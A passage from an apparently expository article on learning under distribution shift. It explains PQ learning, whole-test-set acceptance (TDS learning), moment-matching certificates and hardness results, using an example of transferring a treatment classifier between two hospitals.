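However, the constants in the lower bound are much smaller than those in ε*. For d = 11 and 100,000 records, the lower bound on the sum of accepted error and rejection is about 0.09 per cent, while the upper bound is 31 per cent. Rejectron may therefore do much better in practice than its guarantee, and a better proof might show this. Even so, the lower bound implies that reducing the sum to 1 in 100,000 requires at least about 860 million labelled records for the hardest classes with d = 11.

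Users can also lower ε to get fewer errors but more rejections. If some rule in the class is correct for everyone, the share of B's existing records that the algorithm accepts and misclassifies is certain to be at most ε. With d = 11 and 10 million records from each hospital, the bound on rejections at A is about 0.5 per cent for ε = 1 per cent, 5.3 per cent for ε = 0.1 per cent, and 53 per cent for ε = 0.01 per cent. At ε = 1 in 100,000, the bound exceeds 100 per cent and gives no information. If ε is below 1/n, the algorithm rejects every patient at B whose outcome A's records do not determine, and it makes no errors on the rest.

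The guarantee is valuable because it covers every Q, including distributions nobody has thought of and test sets designed by an adversary. An error-free test on 200 of B's patients would give a much tighter limit on errors, 1.5 per cent, but it requires outcomes from B, and its result may no longer apply when B's patients change.

### When no rule is perfect

These results assume that some rule in the class is correct about every patient. The guarantee weakens quickly if even the best rule makes a few errors. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if some rule errs on at most a known share η of patients at each hospital, no algorithm can guarantee that the sum of accepted error and rejection is below √(η/8), which is 3.5 per cent when η is 1 per cent.

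Suppose 14 kinds of patient each make up 0.5 per cent of A's patients, and B treats only these 14 kinds, in equal numbers. Nobody in A's records benefits, but at B exactly one kind does. The rule "only this kind benefits" is wrong for 0.5 per cent of patients at A and none at B, but A's records don't show which kind it is. A learner that abstains on all 14 kinds makes no prediction for 7 per cent of A's patients, while one that predicts "no benefit" for all of them is wrong for about 7 per cent of B's.

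When η is 1 per cent, Rejectron guarantees at most about 30 per cent accepted errors and 57 per cent rejections in this setting, however many records there are. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) proves a better bound for training distributions of a suitable known form, such as a Gaussian. If the rule with the lowest joint error λ errs on 1 per cent of patients at each hospital, this bound allows about 11 per cent accepted errors when rejections are limited to 20 per cent.

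Purely random errors in A's labels are less of an obstacle in principle. Goldwasser and colleagues show that an ERM can first correct the labels using extra records from A. But the number of extra records grows like dn²/δ², which is more than ten trillion for n = 10,000, d = 11 and δ = 0.01.

### Limits of the guarantee

Accepted error is the share of all patients at B for whom the classifier gives a wrong answer. The error rate among the patients it accepts can be much higher. Suppose the bound on accepted error is 2.4 per cent, so the classifier may be wrong about up to 24 of 1,000 patients. If it accepts 900 of them, its error rate among accepted patients is at most 2.7 per cent. If it accepts only 30, that rate could be as high as 80 per cent. To calculate this limit, B can count the patients the classifier accepts and divide the bound by their share of all patients.

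The guarantee also requires the labelling rule to be the same at both hospitals. If the two hospitals' records look alike but the treatment helps nobody at B, Rejectron will abstain on almost none of B's records, and every prediction of benefit at B will be wrong.

Someone still has to decide about each patient the classifier refuses, which may take a doctor's time or an expensive test, and some of these patients would otherwise have received a correct answer. The refused patients can also come mainly from one group. Suppose a group makes up 2 per cent of A's patients and 30 per cent of B's. A rejection rate of 1 per cent at A could mean that the classifier refuses half of this group and nobody else. If it does the same at B, 15 per cent of B's patients will go without an answer, all from this group.

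Goldwasser and colleagues warn about this, citing commercial software that guesses people's gender from photographs and is highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because its developers trained it on light-skinned ones. They say developers should not use PQ learning in such cases, but should collect more diverse data or sometimes avoid machine learning altogether. They also worry that the option to abstain will give developers an excuse not to collect representative data, and that flagging unusual people may expose some who prefer to remain anonymous.

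### Putting a price on abstention

PQ learning limits errors and rejections separately. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) instead combines them into one loss, in which an error counts as 1 and an abstention as a smaller fixed amount, a. The aim is to keep the average loss per patient at B low. If a doctor's review counts a twentieth as much as a wrong treatment, a is 0.05.

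Their algorithm first trains a classifier h on A's records. For every rule in the class that fits those records, it then considers what the cost at B would be if that rule were the true one, and it chooses which of B's patients to refuse so that the highest of these costs is as low as possible. This calculation uses only A's labelled records and B's unlabelled ones, so the algorithm doesn't need to know P, Q or the true rule. It may refuse a patient with some probability, such as one half. Like Rejectron, it relies on an ERM for its searches.

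Averaged over possible samples, the cost per patient is at most

a × (total variation distance between P and Q) + 2d log₂(3n)/n.

The first term accounts for abstaining where the hospitals' patients differ. The second is about as small as the classical bound for Q = P, and is 0.4 per cent for d = 11 and 100,000 records from each hospital. If a is 0.05 and the distance is 20 per cent, the average cost is at most 0.014. Per 1,000 patients, that is equivalent to 14 errors, 280 abstentions, or some mixture of the two. With the same data, PQ learning guarantees only that accepted errors are below 21 per cent.

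The bound can be lower than √(d/n) because it does not limit rejections at A. In the example with 283 kinds of patient, the total variation distance is almost 1, so under the bound the algorithm may abstain on every patient at B, incurring a loss of *a* for each. A hospital that wants the classifier to keep answering for patients like A's may therefore prefer PQ learning. One that cares only about its own losses from errors and abstentions may prefer to assign a fixed loss to each abstention.

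Kalai and Kanade also prove a tighter bound for cases like the mushroom example. Its term for abstaining counts only the new species, a tenth of the images, instead of 91 per cent of them, but its second term is ten times as large. For linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a label, they give a polynomial-time algorithm that does not need an ERM for noisy labels.

If errors can kill, a may be close to zero, which makes the first term almost zero too. But the second term does not depend on a. With 100,000 records, it still allows up to 4 errors per 1,000 patients, and reducing it to 1 in 100,000 would take about 60 million records from each hospital. That is far fewer than the 120 trillion Rejectron's guarantee requires, but still more than any ordinary hospital has.

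The bound also limits only the average cost over samples, so the cost on a particular sample can be higher. Suppose A treats only one kind of patient, while half of B's patients are of that kind and half are of another. In about one in six samples of 10,000 patients from B, 5,050 or more will be of the unfamiliar kind by chance. The algorithm can do no better than refuse all of them, so in those samples the cost exceeds the expected a/2 by at least a/200. Kalai and Kanade show that no algorithm can avoid such variation. A hospital can rely on the average if it repeats the procedure every month, but has to allow for an unlucky sample if it will use the procedure only once.

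## Guarantees by accepting or rejecting a whole test set

With PQ learning, hospital B must decide how to handle every patient the classifier abstains on. In 2023, Klivans and colleagues proposed a simpler arrangement called testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning). The learner examines all of B's records together, then either returns a classifier that makes a prediction for every patient or rejects the whole set.

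### Soundness and completeness

The learner receives labelled records from P and unlabelled records from Q, and it must meet two conditions:

- **Soundness.** Whatever Q is, the probability that the learner accepts and returns a classifier with an error rate above ε under Q is at most δ.
- **Completeness.** If Q equals P, the learner accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

Soundness and completeness are useful only together, because a learner that always rejects is sound and one that always accepts is complete. The basic version again requires some rule in the concept class to be correct for everyone at both hospitals.

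If the hospitals differ at all, the learner may reject even though its classifier would have made no errors at B, so a rejection is weak evidence that the classifier would do badly there. An acceptance is strong evidence that it would do well, provided B does not keep submitting records until it gets one. With δ at 1 per cent, a hospital that submits 100 different sets of records could receive one false acceptance on average. If the learner accepts a certain kind of population only 2 per cent of the time, half of those acceptances could be false.

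A single verdict suits a hospital that has to decide whether to adopt a classifier. If the learner accepts the test set, every patient gets an answer, the error rate applies to all of them, and B needs no staff to handle refusals. B keeps its current practice if the learner rejects the set. Separate verdicts for each patient are better when most of B's patients resemble A's but a minority do not, because that minority can cause the learner to reject the whole set.

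### Why B cannot just test whether the patients are alike

Klivans and colleagues point out that, even in simple cases, testing whether P and Q are the same distribution requires a number of records that grows exponentially with the number of measurements. This is a problem for the obvious approach of using A's classifier if the test finds that they are the same.

If each patient's record consists of 100 yes-or-no answers, there are 2^100 possible records. Patients at A are equally likely to have any of them, while patients at B only have records from a randomly chosen half. Until a record repeats, B's data look exactly like A's, since both are lists of different random records. The first repeat will take roughly 2^50 patients, or about a quadrillion.

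The test is also stricter than B needs, because B can use the classifier safely if its patients differ from A's only in ways that don't affect the answer. The discrepancy from the domain adaptation bound measures the differences that matter, but it is intractable to compute even for halfspaces. TDS learners therefore use conditions that are easier to check and still guarantee a low error.

### Counting patients near the boundary

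In the blood-marker example, A's records show that the true cut-off lies between 40 and 42, so the classifier can be wrong only about patients in that range. In the disagreement region method, B counts how many of its patients fall there and rejects the whole test set if there are too many. Balcan and colleagues' learner instead abstains on the patients in that range.

The method also works for halfspaces whose boundary passes through the centre of A's data. Suppose each record has 20 measurements, which A's researchers have rescaled so that P is a standard Gaussian, meaning that each measurement independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. By the classical bound, about 2.5 million labelled records are enough to learn the direction of the boundary to within 0.001 radians, with 99 per cent confidence. A patient is in doubt only if their distance from the learned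 boundary is less than about a thousandth of their distance from the centre.

About 34 in 10,000 of A's patients are this close. For a limit of 1 per cent, Klivans and colleagues reject the whole test set if the share of records in doubt is more than three-quarters of the limit, which is 75 of 10,000 records from B. If B's patients are like A's, the count will almost certainly stay below 75. If more than 1 per cent of B's future patients are in doubt, the probability of a count of 75 or fewer is below 1 per cent. So after an acceptance, B can be about 98 per cent confident that the classifier errs on at most 1 per cent of its patients.

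Rejectron would need about 120 million records from each hospital to guarantee the same limit on errors. The method described here needs fewer because it assumes that P is Gaussian, though it places no restrictions on Q.

A variant handles treatments that help only patients who meet several linear conditions at once, which geometrically means patients in an intersection of halfspaces. In *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024) give a learner that uses A's records to draw up a short list of candidate rules. All of them fit A's data well, and at least one is nearly correct at B. The learner then checks whether the candidates agree on almost all of B's patients. If they do, every candidate must be nearly correct at B, and the learner can return any of them.

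### When the boundary is far from the centre

Counting fails if the boundary is very far out. With 100 measurements and a boundary 10 standard deviations from the centre, only about one in 10^23 of A's patients lies beyond it. All of A's records then have the same label, so the learner cannot tell from them which direction the boundary lies in. Yet nearly half of A's patients are at least 10 standard deviations from the centre, because modest deviations on 100 measurements add up. Each of these patients lies beyond the boundary of some rule that fits the records. The learner would therefore have to reject the test set even if B's patients were exactly like A's.

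A 2025 poster by Stavropoulos describes a simple learner for a true rule that predicts benefit if w·x ≥ τ. Here x is the patient's record, w is a direction of length 1, and τ is the distance of the boundary from the centre. The learner uses one method when this distance is below 1/√ε and another when it is above, where ε is the error limit. For an error limit of 1 per cent, it switches at a distance of 10.

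If the boundary is nearer than that, the learner can recover it from A's records. Let f(x) be 1 for patients who benefit and 0 for the others. For a Gaussian P,

average of f(x)x = (e^(−τ²/2)/√(2π)) × w.

If A's researchers add up the records of the patients who benefited, the sum points in the direction w, because deviations in all other directions cancel out. They then choose the best cut-off along that direction. The learner counts B's patients for whom a slightly different direction or cut-off would change the answer, and accepts the test set if there are few.

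If the boundary is farther out, the learner predicts "no benefit" for everyone. It is then wrong only about patients beyond the boundary, so it needs to show that B has few of them. For any distribution Q and any distance t,

share of B's patients with w·x ≥ t ≤ (average of (w·x)² at B)/t²,

because every such patient contributes at least t² to the average.

The learner doesn't have w and doesn't need it. Multiplying out (w·x)² gives a weighted sum of products of two measurements. With 20 measurements there are 210 such products, counting squares, and their averages are called second moments. If B's second moments match those of a standard Gaussian, the average of (w·x)² is 1 in every direction, so at most 1 per cent of B's patients can lie 10 or more from the centre in any given direction.

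This certificate holds whatever B's patients are like. If B assumed that its patients followed a Gaussian, it would get about one in 10^23, but nobody would have checked that assumption, and the figure could be far too low. For example, if 0.5 per cent of patients are at +10, 0.5 per cent are at −10 and the rest are at 0, the second moment is also 1, but 1 per cent of patients are at a distance of 10.

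A hospital could not learn from its own records that a boundary is 10 standard deviations from the centre. If none of a million patients at A benefited, then by the rule of three fewer than 3 in a million do, so the boundary is at least 4.5 standard deviations from the centre. Matching second moments then guarantees only that the error at B is at most 4.9 per cent. Matching the averages of products of four or six measurements gives tighter limits. The table shows the largest possible share of B's patients at or beyond each distance from the centre along a given direction, counting both ends.

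| What B checks | Averages for 20 measurements | Distance 4.5 | Distance 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products of two | 210 | 4.9% | 1% |
| Products of four | 8,855 | 0.73% | 0.03% |
| Products of six | 177,100 | 0.18% | 0.0015% |
| Nothing, but assumes a Gaussian | 0 | 1 in 150,000 | 1 in 7 × 10^22 |

The full algorithm of Klivans and colleagues checks products of more measurements as ε shrinks, with the number growing like log(1/ε). It chooses between the two methods by counting how often the less common label appears in A's records.

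The conclusion that the boundary is at least 4.5 standard deviations from the centre depends on P being Gaussian. Suppose A turns away the sickest patients, so that no record is more than 3 standard deviations from the centre. If none of A's patients benefited, the boundary might then be just beyond 3, and matching second moments would allow errors on up to 11 per cent of B's patients. A's researchers should therefore check the shape of their own data before they rely on the certificate.

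Boundaries far from the centre are hard for any method. Klivans and colleagues showed in 2024 that a distribution can match many of a Gaussian's moments exactly and still include patients far out in one unknown direction, whom a learner for general halfspaces has to detect. The problem disappears if both outcomes are reasonably common at A. For example, if at least 1 per cent of A's patients have each outcome, the halfspace's boundary is within 2.33 standard deviations of the centre, and counting patients near it is enough.

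### Moment matching and sandwiching polynomials

The far-out certificate is a special case of moment matching, which also works for more complicated rules. For every product of up to a certain number of measurements, the learner compares the average at B with the average under P, and it rejects if any pair of averages differs too much. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to A's labelled records and predicts according to whether the polynomial's value is above a threshold. The degree of a polynomial is the largest number of measurements it multiplies together in one term.

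The obstacle is that the true rule f is not a polynomial. Even if a polynomial is close to f for nearly all of A's patients, it may be far from f for patients who are common only at B, and matching moments would not reveal this. The proof therefore uses two sandwiching polynomials, one that is never above f and one that is never below it:

p_down(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p_up(x) for every x.

They must also be close together on average under P. Klivans and colleagues measure closeness by the average of (p_up − p_down)².

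The far-out rule is sandwiched between p_down = 0 and p_up = (w·x)²/t², where t is the boundary's distance from the centre. The upper polynomial is never negative, and it is at least 1 wherever f is 1. The average gap under P is 1/t², or 1 per cent for t = 10, which matches the earlier certificate. Boundaries near the centre need a much higher degree, because the polynomials have to rise steeply from 0 to 1.

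If a sandwich exists, the guarantee carries over to B. The fitted polynomial p and p_down are both close to f on A's records, so the average of (p − p_down)² is small at A. This square is a polynomial, and its average is a combination of averages that B has compared with A's, so it is small at B too. The same is true of (p_up − p_down)². Since f lies between p_down and p_up for every patient, p is also close to f at B. The proof only requires that the sandwiching polynomials exist, so the learner never has to find them.

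Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, need only the average of p_up − p_down to be small, which holds at much lower degrees for some classes. In return, B also compares averages that count only patients for whom the classifier h predicts benefit. If h and f are 1 for benefit and 0 otherwise, then

share of patients on whom h and f disagree ≤ average of [h(1 − p_down) + (1 − h)p_up].

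Where h predicts benefit, h and f disagree if f is 0, and 1 − f is at most 1 − p_down. Where h predicts no benefit, they disagree if f is 1, and f is at most p_up. Together, these inequalities give an upper bound on how often h and f disagree, and B has compared every average in that bound with A's. At A, the bound exceeds the true disagreement by at most the average gap between p_up and p_down. So h and f can disagree only slightly more often at B than at A, and this holds for every rule f in the class at once.

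This method separates training from testing. A company could train the classifier on A's data and send B the finished rule with a list of averages. B could then run the test on its own records without seeing A's or sharing its patients' data.

The degree depends on how complicated the rules are. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2026), in *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension*, replace the jump at a rule's boundary with a gentle slope just outside it. They approximate the sloping function with a polynomial that is accurate near the centre, then add another that is tiny there and grows fast enough farther out to keep the total above f. For rules that combine k halfspaces in any way, their construction needs a degree that grows roughly like k^5, whereas earlier constructions needed a degree exponential in k.

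### Accepting harmless shifts

A learner that requires matching moments will often reject a test set unnecessarily. Suppose B's patients are exactly like A's, but a clerk has entered one measurement in the wrong units for one patient in 10,000, giving a value 200 standard deviations from the mean. These errors add 0.0001 × 200² = 4 to the average square, which rises from 1 to 5. The learner rejects, although the mistake could affect its answer for only 0.01 per cent of patients. Goel and colleagues point out that moment matching can reject shifts whose total variation distance is far below the permitted error.

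They repaired this with tolerant learners, which must also accept whenever that distance is at most about ε. The poster by Stavropoulos outlines a version for far-out boundaries:

1. Find the direction in which B's records are most spread out. If the average square in that direction is 10 or less, go to step 3.
2. Find a distance beyond which B's patients are at least twice as common as a Gaussian predicts. Remove everyone beyond it and return to step 1.
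3. Accept if the algorithm has removed only a small share of patients, on the order of ε.

If the hospitals are similar, the algorithm removes few patients. At least half of those it removes are in excess of what P predicts, and the total excess cannot exceed the total variation distance, so the fraction removed is at most about twice that distance. In the clerk's case, the algorithm removes 0.01 per cent of the records and accepts. The certificate is weaker, however, because an average square of up to 10 allows 10 per cent of the remaining patients to lie beyond distance 10, and B gets a limit of 1 per cent only beyond a distance of about 32.

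Large shifts can be harmless too. If B's patients vary half as much as A's on every measurement, their average squares are 0.25 instead of 1, so a matching test rejects them even though they are less likely to lie far out. The universal learners of Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2024) accept any population that meets two general conditions, which limit how many patients lie far from the centre and how many crowd together near any boundary. For far-out rules, the learner only has to check that the average square is below some constant in every direction. With a constant of 2, at most 2 per cent of B's patients lie beyond distance 10. Such a learner can accept a hospital whose patients form several distinct groups, if each group is spread out enough.

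Tolerance is harder to achieve when the learner may refuse individual patients, because refusals cannot always make the averages match. Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) give an example in which A's patients are spread evenly from −1 to 1, B's are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the rule predicts benefit for values of 0 or above. A learner that refuses few patients at A must accept nearly all of B's, so it predicts benefit for almost everyone it accepts at B but for only half of A's patients.

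They therefore replaced matching with a one-sided limit. For every nonnegative polynomial, the average at B may be at most R times the average at A, with patients the classifier predicts will benefit counted separately from the rest. In the example, R = 2 is enough. If a polynomial's average exceeds the limit, patients for whom the polynomial is large must be much more common at B than at A, so the learner refuses to classify them and checks again. The same procedure yields tolerant verdicts on whole test sets.

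### Turning one verdict into many

B can easily use a PQ learner to accept or reject a whole test set. B runs the learner on its records, counts the refusals, and rejects the whole set if the share refused is much above ε. If B's patients are like A's, the learner will refuse few records. If B accepts the set, the classifier's error on all of it is at most the error on the records the learner accepted plus the small share it refused.

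The 2026 equivalence proof by Klivans and colleagues shows that any TDS learner that works for every training distribution can be used to identify which test examples are unusual. This is surprising because a single verdict on 10,000 patients does not reveal which of them are unusual.

If the TDS learner accepts B's records, the PQ learner uses its classifier and refuses nobody. If it rejects them, the rejection helps distinguish B's records from A's, since the TDS learner would almost certainly have accepted records from A. Suppose it accepts 99 per cent of sets of 10,000 unlabelled records from A, but only 9 per cent of such sets from B. If the records in a set from A are replaced with B's one at a time, the acceptance rate falls by 90 percentage points over 10,000 replacements, so at least one replacement must lower it by 0.009 points or more. The PQ learner can then test a single patient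 by putting that patient's record in that position and fixing suitable records in the other 9,999. The TDS learner is very slightly more likely to accept the resulting set if the patient comes from A.

This test is barely better than guessing, so the algorithm has to combine many such tests, a technique called boosting. Ordinary boosting gives more weight to patients whom earlier tests misclassified and then runs the learner again. But the TDS learner might accept the reweighted patients, and its classifier would then have low error only on that artificial mixture, not on B's real population.

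The new algorithm instead sends patients through a branching program, a network of junctions where a test decides which way each patient goes. At every junction it runs the TDS learner afresh on the patients from A and B who arrive there. If the learner rejects them, the algorithm builds a new test and sends them on. Patients end up in one of three kinds of region:

- In regions where the TDS learner accepts, the algorithm uses the classifier that the learner returns.
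- In regions that contain almost only B's patients, it refuses to answer. These regions hold at most a share ε of A's patients.
- In regions that contain almost only A's patients, it can give any answer, because at most a share ε of B's patients end up there.

Accepted errors at B are therefore at most about 2ε, and refusals at A at most about ε.

The result is mainly theoretical. The branching program has on the order of m² log(1/ε) layers, where m is the number of records the TDS learner uses. For 10,000 records and ε at 1 per cent, that is several hundred million layers. The method also can't use the Gaussian learners described above, because the patients who reach a given junction no longer follow a Gaussian. The main consequence of the result is that, without assumptions on P, known obstacles to efficient PQ learning also apply to TDS learning.

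### When no rule is right at both hospitals

If no rule in the class is perfect, the error bound again includes the joint error λ. No TDS learner can avoid this, because completeness requires it to accept whenever B's patients look exactly like A's, even if every outcome at B is reversed. Learners can still differ in how far their bounds exceed λ. The first general theorem for moment matching allowed an error of 32λ + ε, so a joint error of 1 per cent gave a bound above 32 per cent. In 2024, Chandrasekaran and colleagues reduced the bound to λ + opt + ε, where opt is the lowest error of any rule in the class on A's patients.

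Training for shift multiaccuracy removes opt, as Stavropoulos showed in 2026. Instead of just making few errors on A's records, the classifier must satisfy the following condition for every rule f in the class:

share of B's patients on whom h and f disagree ≤ error of f at A + ε.

Let f* be the rule that achieves λ. As in the proof of the domain adaptation bound, the error of h at B is at most the error of f* at B plus the share of B's patients on whom h and f* disagree. The condition limits that share to the error of f* at A plus ε, so the error of h at B is at most λ + ε.

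An example shows the purpose of the extra term. Suppose the two hospitals have the same mix of patients, and one group makes up 20 per cent of them. Half of this group benefits at A, but it is impossible to tell from the records which half. Everyone else's outcome is easy to predict. The rules "this whole group benefits" and "nobody in this group benefits" both err on 10 per cent of A's patients, so an ERM may choose either. If nobody in the group benefits at B, λ is 10 per cent. An ERM that chose the first rule errs on 20 per cent of B's patients, which is λ + opt. A classifier that tosses a coin for each patient in the group satisfies the new condition and errs on only 10 per cent of B's patients.

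The coin protects against unknown differences in outcomes at B, but it can increase errors when outcomes do not differ. Suppose instead that 90 per cent of patients with the same record benefit at both hospitals. Predicting benefit for all of them is wrong 10 per cent of the time. A classifier that predicts benefit for a random 90 per cent of them also satisfies the condition, but it is wrong 18 per cent of the time.

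Two patients with identical records could also receive different advice, which doctors might find hard to defend. Stavropoulos notes that random predictions may be unavoidable in general, but that standard techniques can remove the randomness if no single record is too common.

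## What exponential and polynomial running times tell you

To use a guarantee, hospitals A and B need enough records and a computer that can find the answer in them before patients need treatment. A theorem can establish whether there are enough records without establishing whether the computer will finish in time.

### Enough records and enough time

Suppose each patient's record consists of 100 yes-or-no answers, and a treatment helps exactly those patients who answer yes to questions 3 and 40 and no to question 71. A rule like this, which requires certain answers to certain questions, is called a conjunction. For each question, a conjunction can require a yes, require a no, or ignore the answer, so there are 3^100 possible conjunctions, or about 5 × 10^47.

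The classical argument shows how many records are enough to choose among the conjunctions. The chance that at least one conjunction with an error rate above ε fits all n records from A is at most 3^100 × e^(−εn). With 11,500 records and ε at 1 per cent, this chance is at most about 0.6 per cent. If B's patients come from the same source as A's, B can therefore use any conjunction that fits the records.

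Finding a conjunction that fits the records is a separate problem. A computer that tried 10^18 conjunctions a second would need about 10^22 years to try them all. A faster method starts with a list that requires both a yes and a no to every question, which nobody can satisfy. For each of A's patients who benefited, it strikes out the requirements that the patient does not meet. The true requirements stay on the list because every patient who benefited meets them, so the final list fits all the records. This takes at most 2.3 million checks, which a laptop can do in less than a second.

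For many other classes, nobody knows a shortcut. In running times, d usually stands for the number of answers or measurements in each record. An algorithm that takes 2^d steps needs about 1.3 × 10^30 steps when d is 100, which would take about 40,000 years at 10^18 steps a second. B cannot run such an algorithm, but it still proves that the records contain enough information, so researchers can look for a faster one without asking for more data.

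A polynomial-time algorithm can make the guarantee usable on large problems, but only if the exponent is small. With d = 100, a laptop can do d³ steps in a fraction of a second. But d²⁰ is 10⁴⁰ steps, about 8 billion times as many as the exponential 2¹⁰⁰.

A lower bound is a proof that no algorithm of a stated kind can beat a certain running time. Given such a proof, it makes more sense to change the problem than to wait for a faster algorithm. The change could be to assume more about A's patients, collect other data or accept a weaker guarantee.

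### General methods that run out of time

Rejectron, the first PQ learner, relies on an ERM. If some halfspace fits every record, a program can find it in polynomial time by linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints. If none does, the program has to choose which records to misclassify, and there are about 10^242 ways to choose 100 records out of 10,000. Rejectron always creates this harder problem because it gives B's records the opposite of the predicted labels and then looks for a rule that fits as many records as possible.

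Klivans and colleagues noted in 2026 that ERM is NP-hard even for very simple classes. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would give polynomial-time algorithms for thousands of problems in scheduling, routing and logic, and nobody has found one for any of these. They added that Rejectron needs an ERM even when A's patients follow a Gaussian distribution.

The domain adaptation bound has the same weakness. B needs few records to estimate the discrepancy, but according to the 2023 paper by Klivans and colleagues, all known algorithms for doing so take exponential time, even for halfspaces and decision trees.

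### Reliable learning and Slice-and-Dice

Kalai and Kanade proved that PQ learning is as hard as reliable learning, up to polynomial factors in running time and data. This shows how much of an ERM's power a PQ learner needs.

In reliable learning there is no distribution shift and no abstaining, but the labels may be arbitrary, and one kind of error matters much more than the other. Suppose an operation helps some patients and harms the rest. A false positive is a recommendation to someone it would harm, and a false negative is a missed patient. Let opt₊ be the lowest false negative rate of any rule in the class that makes no false positives at all. A positive reliable learner must return a rule h with

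false positives of h ≤ ε and false negatives of h ≤ opt₊ + ε.

An empirical risk minimizer (ERM) might make 50 harmful recommendations to avoid missing 60 patients. Reliable learning does not involve such trade-offs, which makes it much easier for some classes.

Kalai and Kanade's PQ learner, Slice-and-Dice, works as follows:

1. Learn a classifier c from A's labelled records. Split all patients into two slices, those for whom c predicts benefit and those for whom it does not.
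2. In the "no benefit" slice, build an artificial dataset. Half of it consists of A's patients with their real outcomes, and the other half of B's patients, all labelled "benefit".
3. Run a positive reliable learner on this dataset. It must avoid false positives, so the patients it labels "benefit" come almost entirely from B. Refuse them, along with all future patients in this slice whom the new rule labels "benefit".
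4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with B's remaining patients until the learner finds less than a share ε/2 of them, or until hardly any remain.
5. Do the same in the other slice with the labels swapped.

Slicing solves the clock-face problem, where no line could separate the points to refuse from the others. Once c puts 12 and 3 in one slice and 6 and 9 in the other, a line can separate the two points in each slice.

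The true rule f makes no false positives on the artificial dataset, because A's patients have their real outcomes and all of B's are labelled "benefit". The reliable learner must therefore find nearly as many of B's patients as f would. The patients f would find there are exactly those whom c wrongly labels "no benefit", so if the learner finds almost nobody, few such errors remain.

Refusals at A stay rare because each round labels very few of A's patients "benefit" and the number of rounds is limited. But for an overall limit of 1 per cent, the proof allows up to about 4,800 rounds in each slice and requires the learner's error in each round to be at most about 1 in 4 million. Learning halfspaces on ten measurements (VC dimension 11) to that accuracy would take about 42 million records even at the classical rate, where error is VC dimension divided by the number of records.

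Kalai and Kanade say that Slice-and-Dice would be easy to build from ordinary software. A programmer can imitate a reliable learner by giving false positives a very high weight, or by labelling only the most confident cases "benefit". But the proof then applies only if someone shows that the imitation meets the definition.

Conversely, you can turn a PQ learner into a reliable learner. Given data with arbitrary labels, you treat the negative examples as A's records, all with the outcome "no benefit", and the positive examples as B's records, with their labels hidden. The best rule without false positives fits all of A's records, so it can serve as the true rule for the PQ learner. The reliable learner then labels "benefit" every patient whom the PQ learner refuses or predicts will benefit. The PQ learner refuses few of A's patients, so there are few false positives. PQ learning is therefore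 at least as hard as reliable learning.

### Conjunctions and a problem from 1984

Conjunctions are easy to learn when the data distribution doesn't shift, but an efficient PQ learner for them would solve one of the oldest problems in learning theory. Valiant asked in 1984 whether an efficient algorithm can learn DNF (disjunctive normal form) formulas from examples. A DNF formula is a list of conjunctions, and it predicts benefit for patients who satisfy at least one of them.

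Suppose the true rule is a list of 20 conjunctions and half of all patients benefit. Each conjunction makes no false positives, and at least one covers a twentieth of the patients who benefit. A rule that predicts benefit only for those patients is correct for everyone who does not benefit and for a twentieth of those who do, or 52.5 per cent of all patients. A reliable learner for conjunctions would find a rule almost as good. Such a rule is barely better than tossing a coin, but boosting can combine many of them into an accurate one.

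*Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs* (2025) calls learning DNFs one of the field's most notorious problems. According to *Low-Degree Learning from Localization Schemes* (2026), the best known algorithm takes about 2^(d^(1/3)) steps, and nobody has improved on it in over two decades. With constants set to one, the step count reaches 2^100 only when d is a million, so a problem without a known polynomial-time algorithm can still be manageable at moderate sizes. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (September 2026) still treated the problem as hard.

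The difficulty extends to halfspaces, because every conjunction is a halfspace. Each required yes has a weight of 1, each required no has a weight of −1, and the threshold is the number of required yeses. An efficient PQ learner for halfspaces would therefore also learn DNFs. Klivans and colleagues used their equivalence proof to extend this result to verdicts on whole test sets, which gave the first hardness results for TDS learning of halfspaces. The results hold even when a clear gap separates the patients who benefit from the rest. If DNFs are as hard to learn as most researchers believe, B can have an efficient guarantee for halfspaces only by assuming something about A's patients or getting more information from A.

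PQ learning is easy for some other classes, such as parities. A parity rule predicts benefit if the number of yes answers to certain questions is odd. Records can be combined question by question, with two yeses counting as a no. If a new patient's record is a combination of some of A's records, the same combination of their outcomes gives the new patient's outcome. The learner answers for such patients and refuses everyone else, so it makes no errors at any hospital if the true rule is a parity. Among 10,001 records with 100 answers each, at most 100 are not combinations of the others, so a learner with 10,000 records from A refuses at most about 1 per cent of A's future patients. Nobody knows an efficient way to learn parities when some labels are wrong, and several cryptographic systems depend on this problem being hard. PQ learning therefore appears to be harder than ordinary learning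 and easier than agnostic learning.

### When certification needs far more data

Other lower bounds do not depend on an unsolved problem. In 2023, Klivans and colleagues proved two such bounds, one for monotone rules and one for convex sets. Under a monotone rule, changing an answer from no to yes can turn "no benefit" into "benefit" but never the reverse. With a convex set, if the treatment helps two patients, it also helps anyone whose measurements lie on the straight line between theirs.

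For a fixed error limit, ordinary learning of either class takes about 2^√d steps when A's data are uniform for the first class and Gaussian for the second. TDS learning takes at least 2^(cd) steps for some constant c > 0. If d = 100 and all constants are set to one, ordinary learning takes 1,024 steps and TDS learning takes at least about 10^30.

An example with 100 questions shows the difference for monotone rules. Suppose all possible records are equally likely at A, while B's patients have only 100 million different records, chosen at random. Half of B's records are special. A patient benefits if, for at least one special record, they answer yes to every question answered yes in that record, so the rule is monotone. Only about 16 in a million patients at A benefit.

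With 1,000 records from each hospital, the learner will probably see no benefits at A and no repeated records at B. The data would look the same if the hospitals had identical patients and nobody benefited, so completeness requires the learner to accept. Yet about half of B's patients benefit, and the data don't show which ones, so any classifier the learner returns will be wrong about roughly half of B's patients.

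A faster computer would not help, because the information is missing from the records. The number of records needed to notice the problem grows exponentially with the number of questions. Outcomes for 200 of B's patients would be enough to reveal an error rate of one half. However, B's patients in this example are very unusual. The lower bound proves that no method works for every test distribution, but B's real patients may be much easier to handle.

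### Hardness results can lose their premises

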